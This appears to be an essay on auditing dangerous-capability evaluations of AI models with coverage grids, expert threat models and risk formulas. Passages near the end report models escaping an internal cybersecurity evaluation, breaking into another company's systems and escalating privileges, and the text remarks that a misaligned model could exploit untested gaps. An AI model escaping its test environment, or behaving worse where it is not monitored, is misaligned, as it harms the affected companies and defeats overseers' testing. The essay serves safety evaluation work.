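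In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark it was, and its position on a map of similar images made by another network. They then separated out the test images containing a pair of values that never appeared together in the training data. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the classifier recognised 76% of the images with only familiar pairs and 51% of those with an unfamiliar pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

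So missing pairs did show where the system was likely to fail. But when Cody and colleagues dropped the fourth factor in early experiments, the relationship between coverage and error disappeared, because darkness and closed loops hardly change when a digit rotates. Similarly, an auditor whose grid lacks the parameter that matters could calculate coverage correctly but learn nothing from it about where a model is dangerous.

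The usual argument for covering arrays also assumes that a test either triggers a fault or does not, but AI evaluations often give graded results, such as a success rate. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated self-driving car that used a neural network to recognise objects. Their scenario had 16 parameters and about 31 billion combinations, and 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of parameter values. They graded each run by how near the car came to a collision, then searched around the closest calls by varying continuous quantities such as a pedestrian's speed.

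In one covering-array test, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car steered away in time. Tuncali and colleagues kept the colours and car models the same, adjusted the continuous quantities, and found a version in which the simulated car crashed. Counting the original test as a pass would have meant marking all its pairs as safe. For an audit, this suggests spending some of the budget on extra attempts near the highest scores, since more time or better tools might turn a near miss into a success.

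Poor elicitation is a further problem for tests that cover many new pairs at once. Suppose the state programme in the new persuasion test fails with its team of agents. The agents may have coordinated badly, or the testers may have fine-tuned the model badly, and either would hide what the model could do under the other conditions. All ten pairs would still count as covered, but on weak evidence. A success would be more informative, and further tests could then change one value at a time to find out which conditions the success depended on.

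A system's context can also combine with its behaviour to cause a failure. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing self-driving cars in simulation, counts pairs of values as well as single values because driving failures often arise from such interactions. If AI agents are similar, a harmless result from one agent does not show that a team of agents would be harmless. Two teams may also produce different results if they are organised differently, and the example grid does not record how a team is organised.

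Some dangerous results may need three or four conditions at once. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser, it had the source code, a team of subagents and more than a day to work. If it needed all three, tests that supplied only two would have missed the break-in. *TestifAI* (2026) identifies predicting behaviour under larger combinations as the remaining challenge for deep learning, because covering arrays spread tests out without modelling how the conditions interact.

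Pairs that omit the capability are especially weak evidence in an audit. Test 1 covers the pair of a lone novice and the public interface, but it concerns weapons assistance, so it provides no evidence about a novice who uses the same interface for a cyberattack. A better minimum is to test every pair of values from the other parameters within each capability. The example suite covers 33 of the 309 consistent triples that include a capability, or 11%. Covering all 309 would take about as many tests as covering every triple, at least 60 even after exclusions, so most developers would have to choose which capabilities to cover fully.

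With threats, unlike software faults, auditors can infer from a failure by well-equipped specialists that weaker actors would fail too. If the specialists in test 6 failed, and the conditions for this inference held, the result would cover 14 further pairs and raise coverage from 35% to 45%. The auditor should report the two figures separately, since the second depends on an inference about people and tools that nobody tested.

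### What a percentage hides

Coverage changes when somebody redraws the grid, even if the suite stays the same. The example grid puts infrastructure and the public into one value. Suppose an auditor splits them, codes the two weapons trials as threats to the public and the power-plant test as a threat to infrastructure, and treats all the new pairs as possible. The suite then covers 51 of 156 pairs, or 33%, and the number of missing pairs rises from 91 to 105. One new gap is a state programme that targets the public, which the old grid counted as tested because of the power-plant test.

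Merging values has the opposite effect. If a developer combined the fine-tuning interface with the public interface, and teams of agents with single agents, its six tests would cover 50 of 111 pairs, or 45%, and would use every value in the grid. RAND already puts ordinary use and fine-tuning by customers in one category, so the first merger would not look odd. A developer should therefore choose its values before it calculates coverage, and recalculate earlier results whenever it changes those values.

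Excluding pairs can also inflate the coverage figure. If the auditor dismissed 41 of the missing pairs as implausible, coverage would rise from 35% to 50% without any new tests. A reader can detect this only if the auditor publishes the excluded pairs.

The percentage also gives every pair equal weight, however likely or harmful the threat, which can badly skew the total. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair cloud services, has 3,623 workable pairs of a fault and a target, but 3,475 of them come from 25 general faults that can each affect any of 139 software units. A suite limited to those 25 faults would cover 96% of the pairs and omit every fault specific to a database.

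Weights can correct for this, but somebody has to choose them. *WM-Cov* combines the coverage of single values with the coverage of pairs:

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With α at one half and equal weights for the five parameters, the example suite would score 62%, because it uses most of the single values. The formula is reasonable for comparing two suites, but a developer could raise its score just by choosing a larger α. Weighting by risk is more useful when the auditor decides which gaps to fill.

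These figures don't measure how good the tests are. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that t-way coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detected. In such experiments, researchers plant a fault and compare the program's output with that of the correct version, so any test that triggers a visible error detects the fault. An uplift trial with four participants, however, could include the right actor, capability and access and still miss a large effect by chance, even though it would count as covering the same ten pairs as a trial with four hundred.

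## Deciding which gaps deserve a new evaluation

The six tests in the example suite leave 609 consistent configurations untested. Many of these gaps differ only in details that one test could settle, and a few are much more serious than the rest. The auditor can shorten the list by grouping the gaps and then ranking the groups.

### Grouping gaps that one test could settle

A convenient way to group the combinations is by capability, target and kind of attacker (a person or the model itself), letting everything else vary. The example grid has 15 consistent pairs of a capability and a target, and two kinds of attacker, so it has 30 groups. The six tests fall into five of these groups, and the other 25 have no test.

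One group contains the 33 configurations in which people use the model for cyber offence against firms. Suppose specialists with a state-sized budget attempt such an attack with an unrestricted model and a team of agents, and fail. If the conditions for extending a failure hold, the result settles 27 configurations, since it applies to three human actors, three levels of access and three contexts. The other six involve developer-internal access, which may give an attacker advantages that the weights alone do not, so they need a separate test or argument.

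If the specialists succeed, testers learn only about that configuration, whereas a novice's success with the public chatbot would have answered the question for many more configurations. Testers should therefore start with the strongest attacker if they expect the model to fail, and with the weakest if they expect it to succeed.

### Ranking the groups

An auditor can rank the groups by the severity of the harm, the expected uplift, the number of actors able to cause it, the uncertainty of those estimates and the cost of a test. A single formula combines the first three. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm that AI adds through one route of attack as:

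added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attacks, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. More capable actors raise N, uplift can raise any of the three numbers, and severity is h. Here are two gaps with invented figures:

| Gap | Attacks a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
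|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups against firms, without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| The same, with AI | 1,500 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |
| State programmes against infrastructure, without AI | 2 | 1% | $5 billion | $100 million |
| The same, with AI | 2 | 2% | $5 billion | $200 million |

AI adds $25 million a year in harm through the first gap and $100 million through the second, so the second ranks higher even though very few actors could exploit it.

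A test is worth running only if its result could change a decision, so the larger risk does not always deserve the next test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend the experiments that could most increase or decrease the uncertainty about a risk. Suppose the developer would introduce safeguards if a gap added more than $50 million of harm a year. If experts are confident that the criminal gap adds between $15 million and $40 million, no likely result would change what the developer does. But if they put the state gap anywhere between $10 million and $400 million, a test could determine whether the developer introduces safeguards. When two gaps are about equally worth testing, the developer should run the cheaper test first.

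The uncertainty must also be one that an evaluation can reduce. An evaluation can show whether a model helps an attack succeed, but not how many criminal groups would attempt one. If experts disagree mainly about the number of attackers, the developer should pay for intelligence on criminal groups instead.

Averages are a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably understate risks in which rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they would model those risks separately. An auditor could likewise list gaps that might lead to mass casualties separately, so that they aren't ranked below gaps that might lead to many moderate frauds.

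Often nobody can supply credible numbers. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing threats to AI agents, uses ratings of low, moderate and high. The assessor lists the objectives an attacker must achieve and rates the easiest way to achieve each one. The least likely objective sets the likelihood of the whole attack, because the attacker needs all of them. An auditor can use this to identify the step that a new evaluation should test. If an attack needs both entry to a network and control of its machinery, and only control is hard, another test of network entry would add little.

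### How SaferAI reduced 560 combinations to nine

The closest published case to this whole procedure is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that SaferAI released in December 2025. The researchers wanted a small set of scenarios to model in detail. They considered five parameters: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence. They dropped defence because it follows from the target, and intent because it follows from the attacker and the type of attack.

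They used RAND's five tiers for attackers. They started from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors for targets, and from a list based on real incidents for types of attack. The companion methodology paper gives 560 possible combinations, which matches five tiers multiplied by the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven types of attack.

Four filters then reduced the number. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which they expected AI to give noticeable uplift, and removed near-duplicates. They revised the selection several times with four cybersecurity experts and ended with nine scenarios:

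| | Attacker (RAND tier) | Target | Type of attack | Estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur (1) | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and email fraud | Higher |
| 2 | Lone professional (2) | The same | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 3 | Lone professional (2) | The same | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 4 | Crime syndicate (3) | The same | Denial of service | Higher |
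| 5 | Crime syndicate (3) | Small firms of that kind | Ransomware | Higher |
| 6 | Crime syndicate (3) | Large firms of that kind | Ransomware | Lower |
| 7 | Leading cyber institution (4) | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 8 | Leading cyber institution (4) | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 9 | Top institution, top priority (5) | Government, defence and communications | Espionage | Lower |

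Each of the nine scenarios has estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, both without AI and with it. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them.

These are estimates, and people supplied the AI-assisted figures for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which nine cybersecurity experts judged. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human reviewer looked for implausible answers. Claude also judged the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

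The two decreases are especially doubtful. Claude's reasoning was that AI tools would hinder elite attackers. That reasoning is now outdated, since GPT-6 Astra needed little human help to break into a browser in 2026. Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities.

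Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, as do scenarios 7 and 8. Comparing them lets the researchers examine whether AI makes larger and better-defended targets vulnerable to the same attackers. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. AI increased the number of attackers and successful attacks against small firms, but had much less effect on large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed. More capable AI drew relatively more attackers towards large sites, but successful attacks rose less at those sites than at small ones.

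An auditor can check whether defences still work by running two tests that differ only in the target, since a single test against a weak target can't show this.

The study also found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access. The researchers reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench, which measure skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Yet the phishing scenario, which depends on social engineering, had the largest estimated uplift from the AI available at the time. That estimate is therefore based on tests of a different skill, which makes a social engineering evaluation a strong candidate for any developer's short list.

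### What the filters left out

The 560 scenarios had to be filtered because, according to the methodology paper, modelling one can take experts up to a month of part-time work. But each filter may have removed threats that an audit is meant to find.

Relying on historical prevalence favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias against new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm. They argue that such attacks would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months, a period that is now ending. They also included some novel elements for variety and asked which previously impossible attacks AI might enable. Even so, all nine final scenarios have human attackers.

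New threats also fit their measure of uplift poorly. They report uplift as a ratio to the risk without AI, which is undefined for an attack that nobody has attempted before because the baseline is zero. Subtracting the baseline, as in the formula above, avoids dividing by zero, but someone still has to guess, without past data, how many people would attempt the new attack.

The realism filter removed scenarios in which amateurs attack critical infrastructure, because amateurs are generally unable to do so. Excluding a threat because attackers currently lack the ability is circular, as the example of the lone novice showed. It also means that the paired scenarios can show whether AI helps a capable attacker move from small sites to large ones, but not whether it enables an amateur to attack any such site, which would be more alarming.

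Filtering by expected uplift requires judging the model's capabilities before anybody has tested them. It also makes the finding of uplift in seven of the nine scenarios less surprising, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected it. The result therefore does not mean that AI increases the risk from seven-ninths of all cyber threats. An auditor can still use expected uplift to decide what to test first, as long as gaps with low scores stay on the list.

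Removing duplicates is the safest filter because a similar scenario remains to represent each one removed. The auditor should first check that both scenarios would need the same test. Two frauds may look alike to a bank but need different tests if one uses a chatbot and the other a team of agents.

The choice of parameters deserves the same scrutiny. Murray and colleagues dropped the level of defence as a parameter, so they had to distinguish small targets from large ones to study it. Intent also can't always be inferred from the attacker and the type of attack. They note that buyers can use stolen logins for various aims, but they modelled only ransomware. Their grid also had no parameter for access, because they assumed that attackers could fully use the model's capabilities.

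Neither paper records why the researchers left out each of the other combinations, about 551 of the 560. The count is approximate because they merged sectors and redefined types of attack along the way. A record would let readers distinguish combinations that duplicate one of the nine scenarios from attacks that the researchers judged unrealistic, which no scenario represents. It would also show which exclusions to reconsider when models improve. A judgement that two attacks are alike will usually last longer than a judgement that AI gives no uplift, which may stop being true with the next release.

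The record does not need 551 separate entries. If the researchers had ruled out amateur attacks on the energy sector, for example, one line would have covered all seven attack types.

### A wider scan

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment chose breadth over detail because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, estimates how likely various chains of events are and how much harm each would do.

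The assessors work through a taxonomy with four main branches: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its affordances (such as tools and internet access) and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harm from incompetence as well as from skill. This would separate blundering agents from scheming ones, which the example grid puts under a single value. In deeper assessments, they also examine pairs of items for harms that neither could cause alone.

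The assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. They can estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody then misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, if those chances were 50%, 1% and 10%, the likelihood would be 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Each likelihood band spans roughly a factor of ten, so assessors don't need to settle whether the likelihood is one in 2,000 or one in 3,000.

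In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The criticism is partly fair, because a table assigns each combination of severity and likelihood one of ten risk levels. Many scenarios in a long list will therefore tie, and a developer can't decide from the levels alone which of twenty equally rated gaps to test first. But Wisakanto and colleagues sample the possibilities instead of listing them all, and assessors choose in advance how deep to go, from broad groups of items to individual items and their interactions.

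The two approaches also suit different stages of the work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Wisakanto and Murray, describes the wide scan as a foundation for more detailed models, but lists coverage of the full range of risks as an open question. For an audit, it makes sense to rate every group in rough bands first, then estimate numbers for the few near the top. The example grid has 30 groups, which a team could rate in a few days.

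### Recording a decision for every gap

Most gaps will not get a new test, and the auditor needs to show that somebody considered them. For each gap or group, the developer can choose one of four responses: test it, argue that existing evidence covers it, mitigate it without testing, or accept it for now. These entries illustrate each one:

| Gap in the example grid | Decision | Reason | When to reconsider |
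|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group; cyber offence; fine-tuning interface; firms; team of agents | Test | Many capable actors, serious harm, and no test uses this access or context | When the results arrive |
| Lone novice; cyber offence; public interface; infrastructure or the public; one agent | Argue that it is covered | Specialists with an unrestricted agent failed in test 6 (supposing that they did) | If the public product gains tools that the specialists lacked |
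| The model itself; persuasion; developer-internal; developer's own systems; team of agents | Mitigate | No agent can change permissions, whatever an employee agrees to in conversation | If the developer relaxes the rule |
| Lone novice; persuasion; fine-tuning interface; firms; chat | Accept | The novice has to send every message by hand, which limits the harm | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the model becomes much more persuasive |

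Mitigating a risk without testing for it works best when the safeguard does not depend on how capable the model is, as when a developer withholds a feature. A filter is a weaker reason to skip the test, because a capable model or a determined user may get past it, so the developer then has to test the filter.

Accepting a gap is the easiest option to abuse, since a developer in a hurry could accept them all. It helps to set a review date and name a person with the authority to delay a release. The reason for accepting a gap should also concern the threat itself. Lack of time to test is a reason to reconsider the release date, but it doesn't show whether the risk is small.

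Each entry should also record the evidence behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to log their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) offers a template with columns for the source of a hazard, the event that triggers it, the users, the assets at stake and the potential effects. The assessment teams it describes typically include people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law. A mixed team helps because an engineer may know that a safeguard exists, while a lawyer may know that customers can ask to have it removed.

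### Who should see the list

A list of untested threats could help an attacker decide where to try first. This danger is easy to overstate, because an untested threat may still face strong safeguards, and a criminal would learn very little from an entry such as "criminal group, fine-tuning interface, firms". The supporting evidence is more sensitive, because it may describe a near miss or show which step of an attack the model can almost perform.

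Secrecy has costs too. Outsiders cannot challenge a weak reason for accepting a gap if they never see it, and researchers may spend months repeating tests that developers have already run while nobody tests the rest. Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts. A gap list could have three tiers:

- The public sees the parameters and values, the excluded pairs, the coverage figures and the number of gaps under each of the four decisions.
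- Regulators and outside auditors see every gap with its reason and review date.
- A small group inside the developer, with a few vetted specialists, sees the detailed scenarios and test results.

Many individual gaps could also go in the public tier once the developer has tested or mitigated them, much as security researchers publish a software flaw after the maker has fixed it. A deadline would stop a developer from keeping an awkward gap private indefinitely.

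Developers may resist even the middle tier, because a written list of gaps proves that the company knew about a threat and chose not to test for it. That could be damaging in court if the threat later materialises, so some companies may prefer not to look for gaps. Regulators could weaken that incentive by requiring every large developer to keep a gap record, and by treating a missing record as worse than a long one.

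A misaligned model could also use the detailed list of gaps to misbehave in situations its developer never tests. Developers should therefore keep the list out of training data and away from files their own agents can open, which also limits how much of the audit they can hand over to a language model.

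## How enumeration compares with threat models chosen by experts

Most developers ask experts in weapons, hacking or AI which threats matter and build evaluations for those, rather than using a grid. A grid takes extra work, so it is worth building only if it reveals threats that good experts would miss.

### How experts choose threats now

Members of the Frontier Model Forum look for risks where the model adds to the risk from existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, a credible pathway leads to it, and it could happen suddenly or be impossible to reverse. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from something a model can do and ask where that could lead. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, then filling in the details with surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises.

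The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies this to hacking. It advises companies to begin with the worst outcomes, state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources, and look for the steps where AI would help most. It then suggests they "consider" mapping each threat to the evaluations that test for it. That mapping would reveal any threat with no test, so it is odd that the Forum makes it optional.

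OpenAI has published more definite rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What the criterion could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Threats whose path nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for harm | Threats that nobody knows how to test |
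| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Anything smaller |
| Net new | An outcome that this actor could not achieve, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Attacks that were already as easy and as cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly undo | Slow harms that society could still correct |

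OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps a second list of five areas that need more research, including nuclear and radiological weapons and models that undermine their own safeguards. Persuasion is on neither list. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models for the tracked areas.

The second criterion is a problem when looking for gaps, because a threat can fail it for lack of a good test. The research list reduces this problem, since OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for the areas on it, but someone has to add an area to the list first.

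These rules are due to change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates back to 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it rated Astra in *Path to Astra*.

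CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* suggests starting from the attacker. Its author, Carter Musheno, is an intern at the Washington think tank. Musheno describes a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder made of the actor's money, skills, materials and contacts. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and a state may need only one more to reach the gate, while a novice may still be far below it after the model has added several. An evaluation should therefore report who the actor is, what they already have, which obstacle the model weakens and which remain.

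### How Google DeepMind looked for costly steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published example of expert selection. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know which stages of a cyberattack AI might make much cheaper, because they reasoned that high costs keep complex attacks out of most criminals' reach.

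They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded, and with databases of major incidents. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured kinds that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

To find the expensive stages of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues picked thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards and recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat every stage without AI. A second expert then reviewed each attack's estimates or made independent ones. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.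 Preparing the malicious software or other means of attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%.

Finally, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished challenges that required the skills behind these bottlenecks. It solved 11, succeeding on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. Other evaluators had concentrated on exploitation, where this model was weak, and paid much less attention to avoiding detection.

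Those scores are long out of date, but how the researchers found the gap is still instructive. In a small enumeration, they took a standard list of seven attack stages, from researching the target to achieving the final objective, and checked which ones existing evaluations covered. Experts contributed estimates of which stages mattered.

### What experts know that a grid leaves out

The strongest reason to rely on experts is that they know why attacks fail. CSIS describes two studies of AI use by people without biology training. In one, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on how many completed a series of practical steps.

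Someone who knows laboratory work would expect these results to differ, because a written plan does not supply the manual skill to carry it out. On the example grid, however, both studies would get much the same code: a lone novice, weapons assistance, and the general public. An auditor could mark that configuration as tested based on the writing study alone, because the grid's parameters describe the attacker, the target, and the means, but not which step of the attack a test covers.

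Experts can also be wrong about which step attackers find difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes bottleneck assessments, which test only the skill that experts think is holding attackers back, from threat simulations, which cover a long sequence of steps, for example in an uplift trial. The result of a simulation does not depend on experts having identified the obstacle correctly, but simulations cost more and experts still have to design them.

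Experts also save effort because they can go straight to the worst threats and ignore hundreds of uninteresting combinations. SaferAI's researchers, who cut 560 combinations to nine, could not have modelled all 560 in detail. But listing combinations takes little work compared with testing or modelling them. Judging the example grid's pairs takes twelve hours, which is much less work than a single uplift trial.

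The saving also depends on which cases the experts consider dull. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

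The example grid contains this threat as the combination of the model itself, cyber offence, developer-internal access, firms, and one agent or a team. Enumeration would have produced it without anyone having to imagine a test turning into an attack. But it would have been one or two of 615 entries, with nothing to mark it as urgent, and it is easy to pick out the right entry in hindsight.

### What a grid makes experts notice

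Experts who talk to one another tend to worry about the same things. In its cyber guidance, the Frontier Model Forum notes that company thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and fully automated attacks. The thresholds generally don't cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. One reason for that focus is that such groups may gain less from AI. But on the example grid, 48 consistent configurations combine a state programme with cyber offence, and the six-test suite covers only one of them. A team could decide that the other 47 don't matter, but it would have to record that decision.

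One objection is that experts choose the parameters and judge the pairs, so their blind spots end up in the grid. This is largely right for parameters, as the missing language parameter showed.

For pairs, the objection is weaker, because judging a suggestion is easier than thinking of it. An expert who would never have thought of "persuasion against the developer's own systems" can see within a minute that employees hold passwords they could be persuaded to reveal. If the expert judges a pair wrongly, the judgment is also on record for a colleague to challenge, whereas a threat the expert forgot would leave no record.

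Writing assumptions down matters because people use them to discard threats. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 analyses of the same software system. The analysts used assumptions for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further study. Each analysis made about seven assumptions, any of which might have removed a whole class of attack. A careful expert panel could record its assumptions without a grid. In practice, a panel that starts from the worst outcomes has no list of alternatives, so it tends to record the threats it chose and not the ones it excluded.

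### Evidence from software security

Nobody appears to have directly compared the two approaches on threats from AI. The nearest evidence concerns STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed for finding threats to software. Analysts draw a diagram of the system and check it element by element for six kinds of threat: spoofing (impersonation), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

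STRIDE is itself a small grid that crosses six kinds of threat with four kinds of element, such as a database or a data flow. A standard chart marks 14 of the 24 pairs as worth checking. Analysts then have to imagine a concrete attack for each relevant pair in their own diagram.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students who used STRIDE over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a publishing system for online newspapers. The other 16 later analysed a version with some security controls already in place. The researchers counted valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats. They concluded that STRIDE was easy to learn but fairly slow, and that the students missed many threats.

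Every group used STRIDE, so the study cannot show whether the students would have found more or fewer threats by intuition. They were also beginners, and experienced analysts might miss less. The study does show that people can overlook many threats even when they work from a systematic list. An AI auditor faces the same problem on a larger scale, because somebody still has to think of an attack that fits each combination, such as "criminal group, fine-tuning interface, firms".

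Later studies have often measured something easier than how many threats a method misses. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares analyzing a diagram element by element with analyzing it interaction by interaction, but it counts only correct and incorrect threats, not missed ones. Missed threats matter most for an audit. Counting them requires a trusted list of all the threats to the system, and no such list exists for a frontier AI model.

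*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) came closer to comparing enumeration with expert selection. Two teams of car industry specialists looked for threats to the same phone app, which updates a vehicle's software. One team used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats first and ranking them afterwards. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those. Each team had six hours after its training.

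| | STRIDE: list first, rank later | eSTRIDE: most important assets first |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | 3 | 4, including a trainee |
| Threats recorded | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague | 15 | 0 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |

The teams found almost the same number of correct threats, but the eSTRIDE team found twice as many important ones and discussed in more detail how each attack would work. The STRIDE team found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early.

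This slightly favours starting with the worst outcomes. Each method had only one team, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the people, and one member of the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late on the last day. The eSTRIDE team also decided in advance what counted as important. That works well for a phone app whose owners know what they want to protect, but an audit of AI tests is partly a search for threats that people have wrongly dismissed as unimportant.

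The 15 vague entries are a more useful warning, because going through a long list encourages people to write something in every space. An auditor can guard against this by requiring a short, category-level scenario for each gap that might get a test, and by dropping entries for which nobody can write one. Microsoft seems to have had a similar problem. An early version of its software generated a very long list of possible threats, which the user had to prune. The later version produced only the pairs of element and threat category and left the rest to the analyst.

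Software testers report better results for combinations. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (2009), by Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and Hunter, describes ten projects in which one group of testers worked in their usual way while another used a tool that covers pairs of settings. On average, the groups with the tool found more than twice as many defects per hour. Part of that gain came from needing fewer tests, and a software tester who runs the right combination sees the program fail. In AI evaluations, each test may take weeks, and poor elicitation can hide a real danger. The trials support using combinations to choose tests efficiently, but they don't show that combinations find more threats than experts do.

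### Attackers who change their route

A grid treats each configuration as fixed, whereas attackers respond to defences. The US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents. Analysts built a large tree of possible attacks, with a branch for each choice or event. They estimated a probability for every branch, including those for the terrorists' own choices, such as which agent to use.

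A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised the department not to rely on it in its existing form. One of its main objections was that assigning a fixed probability to each of a terrorist's choices does not account for intelligent adversaries, who can observe defences and pick the option that suits them best. The committee wanted models in which the attacker decides after seeing what the defender has done.

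An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose criminal groups attempt an attack 100 times a year, 70 times through a model's public interface and 30 times through its fine-tuning interface. The developer then blocks every attempt through the public interface.

| Route | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes before the block | After, if choices stay fixed | After, if everyone switches |
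|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | 70 | 10% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning interface | 30 | 8% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 9.4 | 2.4 | 8 |

The block appears to prevent 74% of successful attacks if groups' choices are fixed, but it prevents only 15% if every group switches to the other interface. The true figure is probably between the two, because some groups will give up or never learn of the alternative.

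The committee's criticism applies mainly to ranking gaps, since an auditor can list them without probabilities. The list is also useful when a developer blocks one configuration, because the auditor can look up those that differ from it in a single value. Each configuration in the example grid has up to 14 such neighbours. Five of them differ only in access or context, which attackers can often change more easily than their target or purpose. Any of these five that is untested becomes more urgent to test once the safeguard is in place.

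Sequences of steps are harder to represent. In CSIS's account of the Hugging Face incident, the models found a way out of their test environment, gained internet access, increased their privileges and moved from system to system. They attacked OpenAI's systems first and another company's later, so both their target and their access changed. A configuration can include only one target and one type of access. An auditor could enter the incident as several configurations, but these wouldn't show that each step made the next one possible.

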